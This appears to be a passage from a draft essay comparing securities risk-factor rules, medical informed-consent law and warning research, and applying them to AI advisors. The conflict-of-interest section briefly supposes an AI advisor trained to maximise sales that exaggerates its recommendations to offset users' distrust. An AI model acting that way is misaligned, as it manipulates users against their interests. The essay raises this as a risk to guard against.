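The frequency categories are so wide that a side effect occurring in 1.2% of patients and one occurring in 9% are both "common", and the leaflet describes both as affecting up to 1 in 10 people. The agency avoids giving both ends of the range because user testing showed that people did not understand such ranges well. An AI advisor could often give the actual figure instead, such as "about 12 in every 1,000 people".

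"Not known" is a useful category because it separates a risk that nobody has measured from one known to be small. The Commission also bars vague reassurance such as "well tolerated" from the section on side effects. An AI advisor that calls a drug "generally safe" gives the user the same vague reassurance, without saying how many people the drug harms.

The scale describes how often a harm occurs, which doesn't settle whether a patient needs to know about it. Whitaker's complication, at about 0.007%, would be "very rare", yet it was the risk that mattered most to her. The scale also doesn't measure an advisor's confidence. In "I think this side effect is rare", "rare" describes how often patients have the side effect, and "I think" indicates how sure the speaker is.

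A provider could still borrow the method by defining "probably", for instance, as 60 to 80% confidence. A regulator could then check whether the claims an advisor marks "probably" are right that often. Drug companies estimate how often side effects occur from trials and safety reports, and the provider would likewise need data on its advisor's errors before its scale meant anything.

### Whether the standard applies to an AI answer

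Doctors need consent for what they do to a patient's body, but an AI advisor does nothing to the user's body, so it has nothing to get consent for. The *Canterbury* court tied the duty to disclose risks to decisions about a particular treatment and justified it partly by patients' almost total dependence on their doctors, whereas an AI advisor's user can look elsewhere. The *Montgomery* judges mentioned that patients now find medical information on the internet, but did not suggest that websites owe them a doctor's duties. A person who asks an AI advisor about a hip replacement must still see a surgeon, who will have to explain the risks.

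The best argument on the other side is that Australian and British courts treat a missing warning as careless advice, not as a defect in consent. A patient who broadly understands what an operation involves has validly consented to it, even if the doctor negligently left out a risk, so the *Rogers* judges thought the phrase "informed consent" misleading. Justice Gaudron, writing separately, said the doctor's duty to inform covers any decision or course of action that carries a real and foreseeable risk. Even *Canterbury* recognized duties that involve no procedure, such as telling patients what to avoid.

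An AI advisor can give careless advice, so the reasoning behind the duty to disclose risks can apply even when there is no operation. It applies most clearly when the user can act alone. Someone who asks about ibuprofen can take a tablet a minute later, with no doctor there to mention the risk of bleeding. The leaflet may mention it, but the person may have consulted the advisor to avoid reading the leaflet.

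The argument is weaker for surgery when the patient will later speak to a surgeon. But if an AI advisor tells someone that a lump is harmless or that a hip replacement isn't worth the trouble, they may never see a doctor who could correct the advice. Advice against seeking care should therefore meet the same standard as advice about something the user can do alone.

These cases do not show that the duty already applies to AI advisors. The courts were judging doctors who had taken on a patient. The *Montgomery* judges said their reasoning was relevant to other healthcare providers, but they did not mention software. The cases are also mainly about the risks of treatment, not the chance that the advice is wrong. A surgeon may have to disclose a 1% risk of paralysis, but these rulings do not require disclosure of how often the surgeon misdiagnoses back pain.

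A legislature could extend the materiality test beyond a drug's risks to an AI advisor's own errors. If the advisor gets 12% of questions about doses wrong, a reasonable person would want to know that before taking a tablet on its advice.

A doctor's duty to tell patients about using AI is a different matter. If a hospital uses software to read a scan, the doctor still advises the patient and must still explain the risks of treatment. Under the patient standard, the doctor might also have to mention the software if a reasonable patient would care, perhaps because no radiologist had checked the result. But "AI helped read your scan" resembles a disclaimer, because the patient still does not know how likely this reading is to be wrong.

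## How courts and regulators have judged boilerplate warnings

The written rules of securities law and medical consent law both reject empty warnings. The 1995 conference report rules out boilerplate, and under *Montgomery* a doctor does not fulfill the duty to inform by routinely collecting signatures on consent forms. But a judge or official must still decide whether a particular warning is good enough. If judges and officials usually accept vague warnings, a similar rule for AI advisors would probably produce vague warnings too, whatever its text said.

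The best evidence concerns company risk factors, which are public, long and easy to compare.

### Which risk factors judges and reviewers accept

Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, studied two groups who assess risk factors. Judges assess them when a company sued by investors claims the safe harbor. SEC staff assess them when reviewing a company's filings, and can send a comment letter asking for changes.

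The judicial sample covers 144 lawsuits in which the judge ruled explicitly on the company's warning. Some suits cover several years of filings, so the sample contains 231 firm-years (one company in one year). The SEC sample has 33,725 firm-years.

The researchers compared the rulings and letters with three features of the text: length, non-specificity and standardization. Non-specificity is high when a warning mentions few particulars, such as names, places or figures. Standardization is high when a company uses the same wording as others. A warning can be vague without being standardized if the company uses its own wording but includes few particulars.

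Judges were less likely to find a warning inadequate if it was longer or vaguer. According to the 2018 working paper, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of vagueness lowered the chance of an "inadequate" ruling by 13.7%, and the same move in length lowered it by 7.6%. Standardized wording drew slightly fewer SEC letters. The abstract of the published article reports the same overall pattern but no percentages.

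The law itself suggests why this result is the reverse of what the official guidance would predict. A judge who applies *Asher* looks for an important risk that the company left out. Suppose one manufacturer warns that "supply problems could reduce our sales" and a rival warns that a strike at its only chip supplier could do so. The first warning covers a fire that stops production at a supplier, but the second does not. Under *Harris*, a warning need not name what actually went wrong, so the rival should not lose for that reason alone, but a cautious lawyer would still prefer the broader warning.

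Cazier and colleagues also found that when a judge accepts a company's risk factors, others in its industry borrow the language more often, even if they haven't been sued. Rulings on risk factors also prompt these companies to write longer ones. A sentence written for one company's circumstances can become boilerplate through this copying, since it is less informative each time a company in different circumstances reuses it.

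AI providers could copy each other even faster. If a court accepted one provider's wording for drug questions, all the others could instruct their models to use it the same day.

### Why the finding may overstate the reward for vagueness

The study measures a correlation, so vagueness itself may not help companies win cases. A company in serious trouble may have more specific problems to report, such as two lost customers or a failed factory inspection. If its forecast was also less honest, a judge could reject its warning for reasons unrelated to how specific it was.

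The judicial sample also contains only companies that investors sued. Specific warnings might prevent some lawsuits, and the sample would miss that benefit. Suppose 100 companies write specific warnings and 100 write vague ones, with these results:

| | Specific | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 100 | 100 |
| Sued | 10 | 30 |
| Warning ruled inadequate | 5 | 12 |
| Share of sued companies that lose the ruling | 50% | 40% |
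| Share of all companies that lose the ruling | 5% | 12% |

The vague warnings do better among the companies that investors sued, but the specific warnings do much better among all 200 companies. These numbers are invented, and the true effect on the number of lawsuits could be small or run the other way. But a company choosing its wording cares about the last row, which a study of lawsuits cannot provide.

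A ruling that a warning is "adequate" also doesn't show whether investors understood it. The judge decides whether the text meets a legal test, usually from the documents alone and before anyone has testified, and no reader has to report what they took the warning to mean.

Even with these limits, the study gives reason to doubt that a ban on boilerplate will be enforced automatically. The effects are moderate, and courts still reject many vague warnings, as happened with American Express's in *Slayton*. But the results show no sign that judges and reviewers penalize length and generality as the guidance suggests they should.

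### What lawsuits and mandates did to risk factors

Corporate Compliance Insights' *SEC Risk Disclosure Rule Changes* traces the requirement to disclose risk factors in securities offerings to 1982. The 1995 Act gave companies a reason to include warnings in their annual reports as well, and in 2005 the SEC required most companies to do so. Because of this change, we can compare warnings that companies wrote for legal protection with warnings that they had to write.

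Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, made that comparison for the years 1996 to 2010. They estimated each company's risk of facing a securities fraud suit and drew two random samples. The high-risk sample had 181 companies that had ranked in the top decile at least once before the mandate, and the low-risk sample had 112 that had never ranked above the sixth decile. A company needed an estimated risk of only about 2.2% to rank in the top decile.

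The median high-risk company wrote 265 words of risk factors in 1996 and 6,602 in 2010. The median for low-risk companies never passed 600 words while disclosure was voluntary, then jumped in 2005. Even after that, it was usually less than half the high-risk median.

Annual reports were getting longer, so Nelson and Pritchard also compared the length of the risk factors with that of management's discussion of the company's results, another section of the same report. Before the mandate, risk factors in the low-risk sample were about a tenth as long as that discussion. In the high-risk sample, they reached about half its length by 2000 and stayed there. After 2005, the low-risk companies quickly caught up on this measure.

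The researchers measured copying by splitting each company's risk factors into trigrams, or runs of three consecutive words. They divided the number of trigrams that appeared in both this year's and last year's text by the number that appeared in either, so identical texts score 1.

Suppose a company changes "We could have excess inventory next year" to "We now have excess inventory next year." Each sentence has five trigrams, and they share three. Together they have seven different trigrams, so the score is 3/7, or about 0.43.

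The median similarity score from one year to the next was about 0.61 for high-risk companies and 0.77 for low-risk ones. Text from two different companies typically scored about 0.01. Both groups therefore reused much of their own text, but companies with more reason to fear a lawsuit revised it more. Both groups updated their risk factors less than they updated management's discussion of results.

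A regulator could run the same test on an AI advisor's answers. The test is good at finding unrevised text, but someone still has to read the revisions because it would miss some of the changes that matter most. Replacing "could" with "now" turns a possible risk into an admitted problem, the change investors wanted from Funko. In a 6,602-word document with no repeated trigrams, that one substitution would leave the score above 0.999.

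The third measure was readability. The Fog index estimates how many years of education a reader needs. It adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of words with three or more syllables, then multiplies the total by 0.4. Text with 25-word sentences and 20% long words scores 18, roughly the level of a master's degree. Before 2005, high-risk companies generally wrote more readable risk factors than low-risk companies, which improved after the mandate.

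Companies under threat of a lawsuit updated their warnings more often and wrote them more clearly. This seems to conflict with the finding by Cazier and colleagues that judges were more lenient toward vague warnings. Both can be true, because a company that fears a suit may take more care over its risk factors as a whole while its lawyers still choose the broader of two phrases in a particular sentence.

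The studies also disagree about whether longer risk-factor sections are better. Nelson and Pritchard treat a longer section as more meaningful, all else equal, because courts have refused protection to "cursory" warnings. Critics of risk factors treat length as a sign of boilerplate. Word counts cannot settle the disagreement, because a company that expands its section from 265 words to 1,000 may be telling investors about real risks for the first time, while one that goes from 6,000 to 7,000 may be adding items that nobody reads.

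Companies also have little reason to delete old risk factors. Nelson and Pritchard expected a company to keep one until it became obviously irrelevant, like a warning about the Year 2000 computer bug in 2001, because keeping it has almost no downside. Likewise, a provider that adds a warning to an AI advisor's standing instructions after one bad answer about ibuprofen will find it safer to leave the warning in than to work out when it no longer helps.

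### Whether investors respond to specific warnings

Share prices are a rough test of whether a warning gives investors new information. If traders already know everything in a risk factor, publishing it should not move the price or change how they assess the company.

Several studies find that risk factors contain information. Nelson and Pritchard cite a 2013 study by Kravet and Muslu, which found more trading and larger price movements around the filing date when companies added sentences about risk. In Nelson and Pritchard's own data, when a high-risk company wrote more than its circumstances predicted, its shares tended to be more volatile the next year and to move more strongly with the market. Before the mandate, warnings from high-risk companies predicted these outcomes significantly better than warnings from low-risk companies, but afterward the difference was not statistically significant.

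The mandate may have narrowed the difference by making the low-risk companies' warnings more useful, as Nelson and Pritchard believe. But the difference would also shrink if the high-risk companies' warnings became less distinctive once every company had to publish them.

Specific wording also appears to matter. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) counted how often companies mentioned particular people, places, organizations, amounts and dates. When risk factors were more specific, the market reacted more strongly to the reports, and analysts were better able to assess the companies' underlying risk.

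*Risk Factor Disclosures* (Filzen, McBrayer and Shannon, 2023) examines the risk-factor updates that companies publish between annual reports. Companies that published updates had lower returns afterward than companies that did not, which suggests that investors had not fully absorbed the bad news when it appeared. The delay came mainly from updates that were important but gave little detail about how the risk would affect the business. Professional analysts also underreacted to these updates.

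Analysts are paid to read these documents, yet they still seem to have missed the significance of warnings that left out the consequences. This suggests that a warning needs to do more than mention the right subject, especially for users of an AI advisor, who have less training and less time. "This combination can cause bleeding, and black stools are a sign of it" tells the user why the warning matters and what to watch for, while "this combination may affect your stomach" does neither.

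Boilerplate may also cost companies money. In *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019), Jeremy McClane studied initial public offerings and found that those with more recycled language tended to be more underpriced, meaning that the shares rose further above the offering price when trading began. If a company sells 10 million shares at $20 and they close at $23 on the first day, it has given up $30 million that investors were apparently willing to pay. One explanation is that buyers demand a discount when the prospectus leaves them unsure what they are buying. Another is that companies that are hard to describe tend to use more boilerplate and also sell at a discount.

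Companies nevertheless keep copying one another's warnings. *Boilerplate Risk Factors*, a commentary by the law firm Allen Matkins, describes a study by Choi, Gulati, Liu and Pritchard of how 3,000 companies wrote about Covid-19 between January 2020 and the end of 2023. The study found "follow the leader" copying of the earliest disclosures. The pandemic affected an airline, a grocer and a software company very differently, so each should have found it easy to write something specific. But the pandemic was also new, so no company had tested wording of its own to reuse. Copying an early filer was quick, and a company whose warning matched everyone else's was unlikely to stand out.

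The harms and benefits of boilerplate reach different people at different times. Investors' uncertainty may lower a share price slightly, but nobody can trace that loss to a paragraph. A lawsuit brings legal bills and concerns a specific sentence, so the lawyer who drafts the risk factors will be blamed for it but not for the lower share price. An AI company would have the same imbalance, since users who ignore a useless warning rarely complain about it.

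### The 2026 argument over shorter risk factors

In a February 2026 speech, SEC Chairman Atkins conceded that the 2005 risk-factor mandate had not worked as he and his colleagues intended (*SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*). As a commissioner, he had expected two or three pages on what "keeps management up at night". Risk factors are now among the longest sections of the annual report, and he called them "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers".

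The SEC had already tried to shorten risk factor sections. Since 2020, a company whose risk factors exceed 15 pages has had to add a summary. Some companies may have cut their text to avoid this, but Atkins said many more kept the full text and added the summary. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026), risk factors at S&P 500 companies averaged nearly 14 pages in 2024, up from just over 12 in 2020. But *Risk Factor Length Still Not Decreasing but Holding Stable* (2023) reported that length had leveled off in 2023 among 440 of these companies.

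A company can comply with a page limit without improving any of its warnings. The 15-page limit is also about a page above the 2024 average, so many large companies probably don't reach it.

Atkins offered two ideas, depending on what risk factors are for. If their purpose is to inform investors, the SEC or the company could publish a separate list of risks that apply to most businesses, such as new legislation, geopolitical conflict and natural disasters. A company could refer to the list and use its own report for its particular risks. If their purpose is to defend against lawsuits, the SEC could create a safe harbor under which a company would not be liable for leaving out the effects of a publicized event that was reasonably likely to affect most companies.

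Moving a sentence that appears in every company's report to the shared list loses nothing, because that sentence cannot help an investor choose between companies. But companies can have very different exposure to the same event. An earthquake might close a software company's office for a week but destroy a chipmaker's only factory. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, argued to the SEC that when a risk is common to many industries, investors most need to know how a particular company is exposed and what it plans to do.

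The chipmaker could add that information to the shared list proposed in the first idea, but the safe harbor might remove its reason to do so. A better safe harbor would protect a company that doesn't mention the general risk of earthquakes, but not one that conceals an unusual dependence on a single factory near a fault.

Companies and their lawyers mostly supported new protection. Eric Juergens, a partner at Debevoise, told Bloomberg Government that risk factors are "like a free insurance policy", because investors cannot easily complain about a risk the company disclosed. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted a safe harbor for events that would affect most companies. Other commenters on the companies' side suggested a page limit, which would force companies to choose their most important risks.

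Nasdaq, which runs a stock exchange, made one of two proposals that would weaken the rule against half-truths. It asked the SEC to state that risk factors are only forward-looking, which could discourage suits over risks that had already happened. That would help a company in Funko's position avoid liability, but an ordinary reader would still infer the same thing from "we could have excess inventory" and be misled as much as before.

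The law firm Jones Day suggested treating risk factors as management's opinions. Investors would then have to prove that management did not believe those opinions or had omitted facts. This resembles the test in *Omnicare*. It is less drastic than Nasdaq's proposal because a company that hid important facts could still lose in court.

Investors' groups opposed any reduction in liability. The New York City Comptroller's Office wrote that "liability drives reliability." The California pension fund CalPERS agreed with companies that boilerplate written out of fear of litigation does not help investors, but it opposed replacing company-specific disclosure with a general list. The US Impact Investing Alliance wanted risk factors to be more specific but did not want their range narrowed.

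The evidence partly supports each side. The results of Cazier and colleagues fit the companies' account that fear of an adverse ruling produces long, general text. But Nelson and Pritchard found that companies with the most to fear from lawsuits revised their warnings more and wrote them more clearly, which fits the investors' account. Cutting liability might therefore reduce both the boilerplate and the care companies take with their warnings. Jasmine Wang of the University of Virginia told Bloomberg Government that changes to disclosure and to litigation have to go "hand-in-hand". Companies are unlikely to shorten their risk factors while they still believe that omitting one could lose them a case.

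The shared list would be easier to adapt to AI advisors than the safe harbor. A provider could keep one page of limitations that affect every answer, such as out-of-date information or a tendency to misread tables, and show it when someone first uses the system. Each answer could then focus on what is uncertain about the particular drug or fund. But an exemption for widely known AI errors would cover nearly every error, since most people have heard that these systems make mistakes.

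On November 13, 2026, after the speech, the SEC announced a proposal to change its disclosure rules on executive and director pay (SEC, 2026). The accompanying document, the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), lists the provisions it would amend, and the risk factor rule is not one of them.

The SEC could address risk factors in a separate proposal. Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* lists one called "Rationalization of Disclosure Practices", which the agency expected to issue in October 2026. *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies*, from the law firm Hunton, named risk factors as a potential topic. It is unclear whether the SEC will adopt either idea from February.

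### What regulators have punished in brokers and advisers

Brokers and investment advisers must also give retail customers a short customer relationship summary, Form CRS. It describes the firm's services, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history, and suggests questions for the customer to ask. Firms had to start using it in summer 2020, at the same time as Regulation Best Interest.

The early cases involved firms that had failed to file the form and deliver it to customers on time. The SEC announced settlements with 27 such firms in July 2021 and 12 more in February 2022. An examiner can establish this kind of violation from a date and an empty field, without deciding whether a customer who received the form would have understood the fees.

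Cases under Regulation Best Interest have tended to concern the broker's recommendation. The SEC brought its first in June 2022, against Western International Securities and five of its brokers, who had sold about $13.3 million of L Bonds to retirees and other retail customers. The issuer had described the bonds as risky, hard to sell and suitable only for people with substantial financial resources. The SEC alleged that the brokers did not understand the bonds well enough to recommend them and had no reasonable basis for thinking they suited these customers.

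The offering documents therefore already contained an explicit warning, which made the brokers' position worse because it showed them who should not buy the bonds. FINRA's first disciplinary case under the regulation, later the same year, concerned excessive trading in a customer's account, which no disclosure could have cured.

These few cases are not a full record of enforcement, and regulators have also pursued firms for hiding conflicts of interest. But they illustrate that officials find it practical to prove that a document is missing or a recommendation was bad. It is much harder to act against a firm whose form is complete and on time but uninformative. If a legislature required AI advisors to display a warning, a regulator would probably start by checking that the warning was there. To show that the warning was useful, the regulator would need different evidence, such as error rates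 for hedged and unhedged answers.

### Signed forms in consent cases

US states use different legal tests in lawsuits over informed consent, so their verdicts give a clearer view of how much the test matters. *Geographic Variation in Informed Consent Law* (Studdert et al., 2007) analyzed 714 jury verdicts from 25 states between 1985 and 2002. Patients won 27% of the cases in states with the reasonable-patient standard and 17% in states with the reasonable-doctor standard.

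The same difference could arise if states that are generally friendlier to patients had chosen the patient standard. The researchers checked this by looking at other kinds of malpractice case, where patients won 36% of the time in one group of states and 37% in the other. The difference therefore seems to come from the disclosure rule or something closely tied to it. The study covers only cases that reached a verdict, and most malpractice claims end earlier. It also cannot show whether doctors in the patient-standard states explained risks better.

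Patients lost nearly three-quarters of these cases even under the standard more favorable to them. A doctor can give a poor warning and still win if the patient cannot show that a better one would have changed the decision.

A signed consent form helps the doctor, but a record of the conversation may help more. Bhattacharyya, Yeon and Harris (2005), in *The Medical-Legal Aspects of Informed Consent in Orthopaedic Surgery*, examined a small set of malpractice claims. Surgeons were less likely to have to pay when they had discussed consent in their office and described the discussion in their notes, and more likely when they had obtained consent on the ward or just before the operation. Careful surgeons may also keep better notes, so the notes themselves may not have made the difference.

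An AI advisor automatically records every conversation, which gives its provider better evidence of disclosure than a signed consent form. The log shows whether and when the advisor mentioned the bleeding risk, and whether the user asked about it. It can also show that the only warning was a boilerplate sentence the user had repeatedly scrolled past.

Texas gives signed forms unusual weight. A state panel of doctors and lawyers decides which risks doctors must disclose for particular procedures. If a doctor discloses those risks on a signed form, courts presume that the doctor informed the patient properly, though the patient can try to rebut this. If the doctor leaves them out, courts presume the opposite.

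Unlike the list that Atkins suggested for companies, the Texas list is specific to each procedure, so a patient facing a hip replacement reads about hip replacements. Doctors also don't have to guess what a jury will consider important, which gives them one less reason to list everything. But a standard list cannot include what makes a risk matter to a particular patient, such as having only one good eye. A panel could write similar lists for the questions people most often ask AI advisors, beginning with common drug combinations, but the advisor would still have to ask each user about conditions such as ulcers.

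---

*Note to the editor, not for print:* I did not use S1, the 2018 working paper. The researcher wrote that another copy was refused with an instruction not to seek it elsewhere, and asked for confirmation, which I don't have. The sample sizes and the 13.7% and 7.6% figures come from your brief, and I can't confirm them from S2 because I have only its abstract. My definitions of the three measures are plain-language explanations that need checking against the paper. I had no source pages for McClane, Hope and colleagues, the Form CRS and Regulation Best Interest cases, the two consent studies or the Texas rule, so what I wrote about them comes from general knowledge and also needs checking.

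## What investors and patients learn from warnings

Judges and regulators seldom ask readers what they took a warning to mean, but researchers have asked many thousands of people. Their studies measure different outcomes, which are easy to confuse. Someone can notice a warning without understanding it, or understand it and still make the same decision.

Suppose a leaflet says not to take a painkiller with blood thinners. A researcher could test whether people remember the warning, whether they can explain the danger, or whether those who take blood thinners choose a different painkiller. The choice matters most, but changing it helps only people who take blood thinners. If everyone avoided the painkiller, the warning would have a large effect but help few of them.

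### An experiment that measured all three

In an online experiment with 14,250 people, FCA researchers tested whether participants noticed and understood risk warnings, and came close to testing whether they acted on them (Delias, Farghly and colleagues, 2022, *Going beyond 'capital at risk'*). They showed each participant two mock advertisements. The first was for stocks and had the usual line, "Your capital is at risk." The second was for crowdfunding or cryptoassets and had either the same line or a new warning in larger type on a red background, which said that buyers could lose all their money and were unlikely to be protected if something went wrong.

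About a third of the people who saw only the usual warning in small type did not notice it on either advertisement. When the researchers printed the same words in larger type on a red background, the share fell to 17% or less.

The researchers then asked six questions about the risks. The new warnings raised the chance of a correct answer by 6 to 10 percentage points. Enlarging the text of the old warnings helped less for crowdfunding and made no measurable difference for cryptoassets. Much of the improvement therefore came from what the new warnings said.

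To approximate behavior, the researchers asked participants to advise an imaginary friend who had saved £16,000 toward a £20,000 house deposit and planned to buy within a couple of years. For cryptoassets, the new warnings lowered the share of participants who recommended investing by 7 to 10 percentage points. They also reduced the average recommended amount by between £423 and £522, from £1,608 under the old warning. Even with the most effective warnings, over 60% of participants still told the friend to put some money into the high-risk product. A broker would struggle to defend that advice under the suitability standard, because the friend needs the money so soon.

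The new warnings also changed how people saw the other advertisement, which was for stocks and stayed the same. In the crowdfunding half of the experiment, 59% of people who saw the old warnings rated stocks at least 6 out of 10 for risk. With some of the new crowdfunding warnings, that fell to as low as 46%. People were also more likely to say that only the high-risk product had a warning. Delias and colleagues note that earlier FCA research did not find this effect, and that showing only two products may have exaggerated it. If the effect is real, an AI advisor that warns bluntly about one fund could make the next fund it mentions look safer than it is.

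The FCA's *Choosing wisely* (2020) reports a similar gap between understanding and choice in two earlier experiments with 1,901 people. Replacing "Capital at risk" with "You could lose all of your money invested in this product" improved understanding of every risky product tested, but made people only slightly less likely to choose cryptoassets or mini-bonds, a kind of high-risk loan to a company, over a savings account.

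Warnings can also discourage people from reading further. The same report describes a 2018 study in which risk warnings in short social media advertisements made people less likely to choose a suitable product, perhaps because fewer of them clicked through to the details. The 2022 warnings had a link labeled "Take 2min to learn more", and 48% of people who saw it clicked. The FCA also tested short question-and-answer pages that interrupted the purchase. These pages improved understanding and made people less likely to recommend the investment, according to the FCA's *Improving outcomes for consumers considering investing in high-risk investments*.

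### "Past performance does not guarantee future results"

US mutual funds that advertise their past returns must warn that past performance does not guarantee future results. The warning is there because high returns generally do not continue, though many investors expect them to.

Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, tested the notice with a fictional advertisement based on a real one from *Money* magazine. People who saw the notice expected the same future returns as people who saw no warning, and were just as willing to invest. A stronger version was much more effective, beginning "Do not expect the fund's quoted past performance to continue in the future" and explaining that strong results are often due to chance.

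One of the researchers, Taha, later doubted in *Exploiting Pre-Existing Beliefs* (2019) that the stronger warning would work as well in practice, because the experimenters had told participants to read the advertisement and then questioned them about it. Someone leafing through a magazine might never reach the warning.

The standard notice fails even when people read it. Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021), in *Fooled by Success*, asked 167 people to imagine investing a $1,000 tax refund in one of two funds. The funds had the same average return, but one fund's returns had risen steadily for 4, 7 or 11 quarters. Among those whose advertisements included the notice, 81% recognized it afterward. But the longer the returns had risen, the more people preferred that fund, whether or not they had seen the notice.

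Participants understood the words but drew the wrong conclusion. On a nine-point scale, they rated the interpretation that past performance is a "helpful but uncertain" guide 7.0 on average, and the interpretation that it is irrelevant only 4.3. The mistake is natural, since a friend who says "I can't guarantee I'll be there by six" probably expects to be there by six.

Johnson and colleagues then tried a stronger notice, which said that scientific research had shown that funds "cannot perform any better than luck", so their past performance was irrelevant. Among 120 people, the average likelihood of buying the advertised fund, on a nine-point scale, fell from 6.6 with the standard notice to 5.7 with the stronger one. Moving the notice to the top of the page made no significant difference. In a third study, 70 people divided $1,000 between two funds. The stronger notice removed their stated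 preference for the fund with the longer run, but the amount they put into it fell only from $604 to $541, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

The strong notice is also somewhat overstated. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that some funds do persistently better than others, partly because they charge less. If regulators judged warnings only by how much they changed behavior, they would reward exaggeration. An AI advisor that is right about doses 88% of the time could probably make users more careful by saying "my dosage answers are worthless", but this would misinform them.

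Telling people what to look at instead may work better. Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton had people choose repeatedly between funds with different fees. The standard notice did not help either 400 experienced investors or 596 people without experience pick the cheaper fund more often. The inexperienced group did respond to a message describing the benefits of low-fee funds.

### Warnings that work better for the company

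Warnings on company forecasts have a different problem. In *Disclaiming the Future*, Asay and Hales (2018) gave 241 people an optimistic press release from an invented drinks company. Half of the releases included a 120-word caution against placing "undue reliance" on forecasts.

CPA Practice Advisor's *Forward-Looking Statements Still Mislead Investors, Despite Disclaimers* (2018) reports that people who saw the cautionary disclaimer rated the company's release less reliable than others did, at 4.86 against 5.36 on a seven-point scale. But the two groups valued the company's shares about equally. Those who saw the disclaimer had noticed it and understood it as a warning, but had not applied it to their valuation.

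In a second experiment, 200 people imagined that they had bought more shares because of the release and lost money. Some learned that managers had probably known the forecasts were false. Among these, those who had seen the caution felt less entitled to compensation than those who had not (3.86 versus 4.35 on a seven-point scale). The caution had not changed how people valued the shares, but it made them less inclined to blame the company for the loss.

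Asay and Hales suggest attaching cautions to particular forecasts instead of placing one at the end. Another experiment supports this idea. It tested the summary, of up to two pages, that the SEC requires from companies with long risk factor sections. In the experiment, 100 retail investors spent an average of 19.5 minutes reading a modified annual report. According to the American Accounting Association's *Connecting the Dots*, adding the summary did not detectably change how risky investors thought the company was. The p-value was 0.456, so a summary with no effect would produce a difference at least this large about 46% of the time.

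The researchers also tested links between each risk and the figures in the accounts that it could affect. These did raise investors' assessment of risk where they should have (p = 0.007). The links made no significant difference to 92 professional investors, who may already have made the connections themselves. The study measured judgments of risk, not purchases, but it suggests that placing a warning next to the number it qualifies is more useful than providing a summary. An AI advisor could write "about $43,200, if share prices stay at 22 times profits", instead of listing its assumptions at the end.

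### The percentage of clients who lose money

A contract for difference (CFD) is a bet on the price of an asset, such as a share or a currency, that the customer does not own. Customers usually put up only a fraction of the amount at stake, so a small price movement can wipe out their deposit. ESMA (2018), the EU's securities regulator, announced that each firm selling CFDs must tell retail customers what percentage of its retail accounts lose money. The rule's *Annex II Risk warnings* requires firms to recalculate the figure every three months and print it at least as large as the main text.

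This warning is much more informative than "capital at risk" because it gives a base rate, applies to one firm and changes when the facts change. *Trading is a losing game*, an audit of CFD trading apps, notes that firms have reported loss percentages from 74% upward.

The warning's effect on customers is hard to measure because ESMA introduced it with several other protections. It limited how much customers could stake relative to their deposits, capped their losses at the money in their accounts and restricted the bonuses firms could offer. If people traded less afterward, any of these could be the reason. The loss percentages don't measure the warning's effect either, because even if half of a firm's customers heeded it and left, 80% of those who remained might still lose money.

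The percentage also leaves out how much people lose. Finance Magnates' *ESMA's 'Loss-Making' Numbers Are Misleading* reports that one firm, Ayondo, added that 70.1% of its losing clients had lost less than £100. That is useful but could make losses look smaller than they are. Suppose 70 losing clients lose £50 each and 30 lose £5,000 each. Most have lost less than £100, yet the average loss is £1,535, so a customer would need to know about both groups.

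An AI provider could recalculate its error rate for drug doses every quarter in the same way, but it would also have to show how serious the errors were.

UK firms have recently raised the opposite concern, that warnings frighten people away from ordinary investments. TISA (2024), a trade association, concluded from large-scale tests that current warnings on mainstream investments do not produce good outcomes for all consumers, though it wanted further research in real settings. Its members profit when people invest, but the concern is reasonable because savings can lose value. With interest of 1% and inflation of 3%, they lose about 18% of their purchasing power over ten years. The Wisdom Council (2026) tested alternatives to the existing warning with both savers and investors, which matters because a warning that suits one group might deter the other.

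### Why disclosing a conflict can make advice worse

The theory behind disclosing conflicts of interest is that customers will then discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by having students guess the value of the coins in several jars. The guessers, who earned more for accurate guesses, saw each jar briefly from a distance and received a suggestion from an adviser who had seen it close up. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high.

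Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid to get high guesses from the guessers suggested about $20 when the guessers did not know about this conflict of interest, and about $24 when they did. After the disclosure, the guessers discounted the advice by about $3 more, but the advice had risen by $4, so their average guess went up from about $17 to $18.

Cain and colleagues give two explanations for the advisers' behavior. Some may have felt morally licensed to exaggerate because the guessers had been warned. Others may have exaggerated strategically, expecting the guessers to discount the advice. The guessers had a harder task, because someone who knows that an adviser is biased still does not know by how much. People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it.

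The effect on advisers has held up better than the effect on listeners. Sunita Sah repeated a later experiment by the same researchers, published in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), and a replication database records her attempt as successful. Like them, she found little or no sign that disclosure led listeners to discount more or made their estimates less accurate. However, Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners received feedback and advisers had a reputation to protect. Patients rarely get such clear feedback, since they seldom learn what would have happened with different treatment.

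In a field experiment reported in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and colleagues mailed patients information about their doctors' financial ties to industry. The patients learned about the ties, but their trust in the doctor and hospital did not change significantly. They may have failed to use the information, or they may have reasonably decided that the payments were unimportant.

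Disclosing a commission could also lead an AI advisor to exaggerate, even if nobody felt licensed to do so. Suppose a fund company paid an AI provider for each sale, and the provider trained its advisor to maximize sales. If users trusted the advisor's recommendations less after reading about the commission, training would favor more enthusiastic recommendations to compensate. Removing the commission would be safer than disclosing it.

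### What patients understand after giving consent

Most research on medical consent tests understanding, usually with a questionnaire. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam et al., 2015) combined the results of 103 studies. About 76% of participants understood that they could leave their trial at any time, and 67% understood its risks and side effects. Only 52% understood that chance would decide which treatment they received. Understanding had not improved over the 30 years.

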